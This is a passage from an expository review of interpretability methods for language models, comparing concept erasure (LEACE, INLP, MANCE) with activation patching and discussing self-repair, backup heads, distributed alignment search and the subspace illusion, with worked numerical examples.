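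The main tasks were verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits in 928 configurations, using methods such as activation patching, adding differences in means, and DAS. They reran each edit with the planted pathways switched off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

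Liu and Chen then tested whether the distance from an edited state to the nearest natural state could identify these false successes. The score (AUROC) is the chance that a random false success is further from natural states than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the gender task, it was between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, so false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. On verb agreement, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. They suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking edit, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

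Distance was more informative when the analysis included unsuccessful edits, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying edits where the pathways supplied most of the difference between the two answers' scores. A large distance is therefore some indication that an edit has activated something unusual, but a short distance is not evidence that a successful edit worked in the normal way.

Liu and Chen instead look at what happens after the edit. They rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. If most of it does, the edit probably worked through unnatural activity. Three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their natural ranges scored 0.82 to 1.00 on this test. They regard those results as a sanity check, because the test is designed to detect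 exactly this kind of activity.

The fourth type of pathway spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. The test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. First moving the later activations toward combinations found in similar natural runs raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen, but the score for gender in Qwen was still only 0.48.

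Neither Liu and Chen nor Grant and colleagues tested concept erasure, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The fourth type is probably the most relevant, since an erased state that lies between natural ones leaves the next layer's neurons within their usual ranges. An experimenter could adapt the test by limiting later neurons to their ranges across all natural text and checking whether the lost accuracy returns. If it did, the damage probably came from unusual activity rather than missing information. If it didn't, unusual combinations of activity could still be the cause.

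Liu and Chen also found that training an edit to change the answer can lead it to hidden pathways. On the gender task, when DAS learned its direction in a model with one of the first three types, 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly from the planted pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had earlier shown how activation patching can create this kind of illusion. INLP, mean projection and LEACE are less likely to find such pathways because they fit their directions to concept labels, not to the model's answers. That reason does not apply to the truth directions of Yu and colleagues, which were trained to flip a model's answers.

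The planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was a form of DAS that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the information. In Qwen, when it had to avoid only a few directions, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended heavily on such neurons. But in the models with planted pathways, the same check had caught 80% to 94% of false successes from the first three types of pathway and at most 2.6% from the fourth. The low rates therefore suggest that standard edits rarely depend on individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but they don't rule out dependence on unusual combinations.

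### Erasing along natural directions

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to erase a concept while keeping hidden states close to those that text naturally produces. They assume that these natural states lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. They hypothesize that edits along this surface damage other information less than edits in arbitrary directions.

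1. Train a non-linear probe to predict the concept, and find the direction in which each hidden state would have to move to change the probe's prediction fastest.
2. Find the nearest natural states to the current state, and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Reduce the state's component along the resulting direction, moving the state by at most 10% of its average distance to these natural neighbours.
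5. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds.

Two variants first remove simpler traces of the concept. MANCE⁺ starts with LEACE. MANCE⁺⁺ also removes the two directions along which the classes' variances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 80 image settings and 39 language settings. The language settings covered sycophancy, gender and safety in the middle layers of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used a new non-linear probe to measure how much of the concept remained, scored as the probe's accuracy in points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They used another probe to measure the damage to a control concept, such as a person's profession when the erased concept was gender.

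When the control probe could lose at most 1 point of accuracy, LEACE left 19.1 points of concept information on average in the language settings. Adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 points. Adding MANCE to INLP reduced the average from 15.2 to 1.8 points. When the control probe could lose up to 3 points, MANCE⁺⁺ left almost no concept information, but it met this limit in only 37 of the 39 settings.

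To test the hypothesis, they compared MANCE⁺⁺ with a version that could move in any direction. With the 3-point limit, that version left 9.8 points of concept information and met the limit in only 30 settings. This supports the idea that natural directions help, but the comparison also changed the step sizes. MANCE⁺⁺ subtracts a multiple of each state's component, chosen separately for each state, while the other version used the average multiple for every state.

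Suppose two states have components of 0.01 and 1, and each may move by 0.64. The first should then move by 64 times its component and the second by 0.64 times, an average of about 32. Using that average for both would move the second state by about 32, roughly 50 times too far. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the size of the steps rather than their direction.

MANCE also doesn't guarantee that the final states are natural. The 10% limit applies to each round, so 60 rounds could move a state by several times its distance to its neighbours. The variants that begin with LEACE may first move states into the gap between classes, and later steps along natural directions might not bring them back.

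Avitan and colleagues used probes to test how well MANCE removes one piece of information while preserving others. They did not use it for amnesic probing, but an experimenter could, because the edited states have the same number of coordinates as the originals and can be put back into the model. The experimenter could then compare the loss in performance with the loss from LEACE. If MANCE removed more of the concept but harmed performance less, that would suggest that much of the damage from LEACE came from hidden states unlike those that text produces.

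## Erasure compared with activation patching

An eraser replaces part of a hidden state with a calculated neutral value, while activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another text. Researchers often use patching to show that some information is sufficient for a behaviour, but it can also show that the information is necessary, depending on which run receives the replacement.

### Patching in two directions

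In the sentences "The dog by the gate ___" and "The sheep by the gate ___", a model has to choose between "is" and "are". The dog sentence has a singular subject, so the model should score "is" higher. The sheep sentence doesn't show whether there is one sheep or several. Suppose the model scores "is" higher than "are" by 4 in the dog sentence and scores them equally in the sheep sentence.

To test sufficiency, the experimenter runs the sheep sentence but replaces the hidden state of "sheep" at one layer with the hidden state of "dog". If the gap rises from 0 to 4, the information in that state is enough to make the model predict "is". To test necessity, the experimenter runs the dog sentence with the hidden state of "sheep" in place of "dog". If the gap falls from 4 to 0, the model needed information in the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation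 patching*, call the sufficiency test denoising and the necessity test noising, and stress that the two can give very different results.

Noising closely resembles erasure, since both remove information from a working run. But noising replaces that information with a state that real text produced. It also removes everything else that distinguishes a dog from a sheep, which matters little here because the verb doesn't depend on the kind of animal.

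Many patching experiments use two definite values instead, such as "dog" and "dogs". Copying the state of "dogs" into the sentence with "dog" both removes the evidence for "is" and adds evidence for "are". If the gap falls from 4 to −4, the copied state was enough to make the model prefer "are". If it falls only to 0, the model no longer prefers "is", but other parts of it still support "is" about as strongly as the copied state supports "are".

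### Two copies of the same information

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small logical circuits to show how the tests can disagree. A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a behaviour. Suppose a model stores the subject's number in two places, A and B. Each copy is 1 if it indicates a singular subject and 0 if it contains no information about number. Both copies are 1 in the dog run and 0 in the sheep run.

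| Model chooses "is" if | Dog run | Dog run, A erased | Sheep run | Sheep run, A patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A and B are both 1 | yes | no | no | no |

When either copy is enough, erasing A changes nothing, but patching A into the sheep run restores the choice of "is". When the model needs both copies, erasing A breaks the behaviour, but patching in A alone doesn't restore it. The model reads A in both circuits, so a researcher who ran only one test would miss A in one of the circuits. Noising A gives the same results as erasing it.

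Redundant attention heads can behave like the either-copy circuit. The both-copies circuit can arise when a later component combines the outputs of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are necessary. Denoising restores the behaviour only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's output already includes the results of the earlier steps. A successful patch at a late layer therefore doesn't show where the model first computed the information.

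The next table shows what each combination of results supports.

| Erasing the information | Patching it in | What the results support | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour returns | The information is necessary and sufficient in these texts | Both edits changed something correlated with it |
| Behaviour fails | No effect | It is necessary but works only together with other information | The eraser did general damage |
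| No effect | Behaviour returns | It is sufficient, but the model has another copy or a backup | Erasure was incomplete, or the patch worked through an unnatural route |
| No effect | No effect | There is no evidence that the model uses it | The model needs several copies but has some to spare |

The last explanation applies, for example, to a model that has three copies of the subject's number and needs any two. Erasing one copy leaves two, so the behaviour continues. Patching one copy into the sheep run supplies only one, so the behaviour doesn't return. Both methods can therefore give null results even when the model uses the information. Results in real models are usually partial, so researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a failure or a recovery.

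### Compensation for removed parts

In the either-copy circuit, B behaves the same whether or not A is present. But some components of real models seem to behave differently when another component is missing, which can hide reliance even when no second copy exists at the time of the edit.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson used. Three attention heads called name movers help the model output the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between the scores for the two names is originally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

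Gong and colleagues looked for backups by measuring how much more removing each head matters once the three name movers are gone. This score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component when researchers measure each component's activity and the effect of removing it alone. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing.

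McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. For 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the model's preferred word. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

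Earlier researchers suspected that models learned to compensate for missing components because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found that a Chinchilla model trained without dropout also compensated, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and found that the rest of the model compensated, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes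 the model overcompensated and gave the correct word a higher score without the head.

Part of this repair needs no other component to take over. Before the output layer, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head often makes the hidden state smaller, so dividing by the new size S′ amplifies everything that remains. The score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × the head's direct contribution,

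if the replacement contributes nothing. With an original score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score gains 0.30 and loses 0.51. It therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise. The same thing could happen after directional ablation or mean projection, because projecting out a direction can shorten a hidden state but never lengthen it.

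### Backups and standing opposition

Apparent repair does not always hide a model's reliance on the removed component. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a word's score and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, but no other component has replaced the first one's contribution.

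Here 0.3x is the first component's real net effect in ordinary runs, so the small effect of erasure is accurate. Patching should also show a small effect, because the later component would respond to a signal supplied by the experimenter too. With a backup, erasure can have almost no effect while patching restores the whole behaviour. Comparing the two tests could help distinguish a later component that counteracts the first in ordinary runs from a backup.

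Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general happens because existing opposition to a signal weakens when the signal does. On the task with Mary and John, ten heads in GPT-2 small could respond to their edit. Seven responded in proportion to the remaining signal, and all seven opposed it. However, such opposition is not always clearly distinct from a backup. In the factual experiments, some neurons that opposed the right verdict came to support it as the signal weakened and reversed.

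Independent evidence suggests that opposition is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the hidden state in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

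The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models on the same kind of task. They split the loss at the output, H, into

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and R is the gain when heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. B is the net response of all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling. At D = 0.5, R, B and N added up to about 0.55 in the 410-million-parameter model, so it did slightly better than before the heads were removed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained.

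Much of the difference came from suppression. The suppressing heads lowered the gap between the two names by about 1.1 in the intact small model and by 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in larger models of another family, OPT. On this evidence, a null result is less trustworthy from a small model than from a larger one, but one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general rule.

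### What compensation does to a null result

Suppose that a model scores the correct verb 3 points above the wrong one, and that 2 of those points come from the erased information. If the model makes up for 70% of the loss, the gap falls only to 2.4. The correct verb still scores higher, so the loss shows up in the score gap but not in the model's accuracy.

The 70% figure comes from removing whole attention layers, and most of the other experiments removed whole heads. These rates may not apply to erasing a concept from a hidden state, which is a different edit. But later layers can also respond to this edit. They could rebuild the concept, read another copy of it, or rely more on a different clue to the answer. A probe for the erased concept would not detect this last change.

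Gong and colleagues' experiments include a more direct check. After removing the name movers, they held the heads they had identified as backups at their ordinary outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The preference for the right name then fell sharply. An experimenter could do the same after erasure by holding later components at their ordinary outputs and measuring how much further the score falls. The choice of components matters, because holding all of them fixed would also block the concept's normal route to the answer.

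Compensation is less of a problem for positive results. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these often stand out even when the model compensates heavily for their removal. But compensation is another reason not to treat the size of an erasure effect as a measure of reliance, since one concept may be easier to compensate for than another.

### What each method needs and mixes together

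| | Concept erasure | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Many texts with labels for the concept | Pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way |
| What the experimenter chooses | The concept, and the layers and tokens to edit | The difference between the inputs, and the part of the model to copy |
| Main source of confusion | Other information that correlates with the labels | Other differences between the two inputs |

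Erasure suits concepts such as part of speech, for which labels are easy to get but minimal pairs (inputs that differ only in that concept) are hard to write. Canby and colleagues point out that researchers need minimal pairs to train a method that swaps a property between inputs, but not to use methods based on probes. Erasure also works on ordinary text, so researchers can measure its effect on a model's overall loss.

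Patching is better than erasure for finding where a model handles a difference between two inputs, because erasure usually acts on a whole hidden state, to which many components have contributed. With patching, the experimenter can copy the activations of one layer, token, attention head or neuron at a time, as Vig and colleagues did with gender in GPT-2. A variant called path patching lets the copied value reach only one later component, which can show whether one component affects another directly or through a third.

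Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to replacing a component's output with zero or its average, because it allows more control. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its internal state also indicates that the text is in English and states a fact about a place. Setting a component's output to zero may disrupt any of this. Replacing it with the output from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same. This argument is weaker against LEACE, which also targets a single concept and is designed to preserve everything else.

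This control also limits patching, which can't detect a component that does the same thing on both inputs. Copying states between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden may show how a model finds the country that each has led. It won't reveal a component that recognises political leaders in general, because both sentences are about leaders. Erasing the distinction between leaders and other people could reveal that component.

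With paired inputs, researchers also don't have to find every correlate of a label. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a copied value may not fit its new context, and recommends combining patching with ablation and testing the result on new examples.

### Learning which part to copy

Copying an entire hidden state from "dogs" to "dog" changes more than number if the two sentences differ in other ways. To copy only one part, let P be the matrix that projects onto a chosen set of directions, or subspace. The patched state is

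h′ = (I − P)h_base + P h_source,

where h_base comes from the run that receives the patch and h_source from the other run. An eraser that projects out the same subspace gives (I − P)h_base. Both edits keep the same remainder and differ only in what they put in the subspace.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this subspace instead of calculating it from labels. In the version that Grant and colleagues describe, an invertible matrix W first gives the hidden state new coordinates. DAS swaps some of these between the two runs and then changes back:

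h′ = W⁻¹((I − D)W h_base + D W h_source).

D is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. For each pair, the researcher determines the answer c that the model should give if the swapped coordinates hold the concept. For example, if coordinates from "dogs" replace those from "dog", c is "are". Training adjusts only W, not the model's own weights, to make these answers more probable by minimising the average of −log p(c). The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the expected answer.

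DAS learns its directions from the model's answers, so they should usually change the output more than a difference in means does, as they did in Tigges and colleagues' sentiment experiment. For the same reason, a successful DAS swap is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

Two benchmarks from 2024 provide shared tests for such methods. *CausalGym*, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, compares them on linguistic tasks such as verb agreement. *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, evaluates how well they separate different properties in a model's representations. Canby and colleagues say RAVEL is broadly analogous to their own completeness and selectivity scores, but designed for swaps between inputs. A high score on either benchmark would show that an edit is effective or precise, but showing that the model needs the edited part takes a removal test.

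Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear version of W could match any proposed algorithm to a network. The linear version is less flexible, but it can also find directions that the model doesn't use.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that a subspace patch can change a model's answer by activating a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary between inputs. The patch does this by combining the dormant direction with another that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The model ordinarily uses neither direction to solve the task.

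For example, let a hidden state have two coordinates, a and d. Coordinate a is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate d is always 0. The model gets the subject's number from a separate signal r, which is 0.4 for singular subjects and −0.4 for plural ones. It chooses "is" if r + d is above 0 and "are" otherwise.

Patching a alone doesn't change the output because the model doesn't use a, and patching d alone doesn't change it because d is the same in both runs. But suppose we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from a singular sentence at (1, 0) into a plural one at (−1, 0). Their components along v differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1). This moves the plural sentence's state to (0, 1) and raises r + d from −0.4 to 0.6. The model switches to "is", as if v encoded the subject's number. A method that learns from the output,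 like DAS, would tend to find this direction.

Erasing v does not expose the mistake. Projecting v out moves the singular state to (0.5, −0.5) and the plural state to (−0.5, 0.5). The sums r + d become −0.1 and 0.1, so the model now gets every verb wrong. The direction therefore appears both necessary and sufficient, although the model uses neither coordinate to tell singular from plural.

Two details reveal the illusion. First, erasing v reverses the model's answers, but a model that had only lost the subject's number should treat singular and plural subjects alike. Second, mean projection, which is fitted to the labels, leaves the answers unchanged. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it removes only a. If erasing with a label-based method has no effect but patching along a learned direction does, the researcher should check whether the patch is working through a dormant direction,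 as in Liu and Chen's planted pathways. The cause could also be redundancy, but then patching along the label-based direction should restore the behaviour too, which it doesn't do here.

Wu and colleagues contested the illusion claim in a reply. The illusion's practical importance depends partly on whether directions in real models are ever completely dormant. Suppose d is 0.1 for singular subjects and −0.1 for plural ones, so the model makes a little use of it. The natural difference in d is 0.2, but the patch along v now changes d by 1.1, or 5.5 times as much. The patch would then exaggerate a real mechanism instead of creating a spurious one. Comparing how far a patch moves each later component with that component's natural difference between the two inputs would help to distinguish a faithful patch from an exaggerated one.

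### Removing and switching on one scale

Researchers can use the same subspace for erasure and patching. Guerner and colleagues used one LEACE direction in GPT-2 both to remove grammatical number and to switch it, and Canby and colleagues used the same classifiers for INLP and AlterRep. Ahmad and colleagues put both tests on a single dose scale. A dose of 0 sets a neuron to the midpoint between its values for two opposite statements, which removes its information about truth. A dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement, as in patching.

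Each pair of statements has its own midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues show that a fixed replacement, such as an overall average, changes some pairs more than others, and may make a large change to a pair whose two values are close together.

Setting a single neuron in the Llama model to its value for the opposite statement reduced the preference for the right verdict, summed over a true statement and its false partner, from 7.78 to 3.67. The model still favoured the original verdicts on average, so the neuron's value was not enough to reverse them.

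Ahmad and colleagues attribute 52.7% of the total effect to the neuron, but this is the loss from a switch, which removes the right signal and adds a wrong one. If the preference changes in a straight line between the two settings, it would be about 5.7 at the midpoint. Removal alone would then reduce it by about 2.1, or 26% of the total effect. The straight lines they fitted to later directions' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 did predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The responses levelled off beyond −1, which is a reason to keep edits within the range of natural values.

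The same design would work for a concept such as grammatical number. The experimenter would fit the subspace to labels or to differences within pairs, not to the model's answers, and then run each sentence with the subspace set to its own value, the midpoint and its partner's value. If the model uses number in a roughly linear way, the midpoint should reduce the score gap by about half as much as the partner's value does. If the midpoint lowers the scores of both verb forms while the partner's value swaps them, the drop at the midpoint probably comes from an unnatural hidden state rather than the loss of number.
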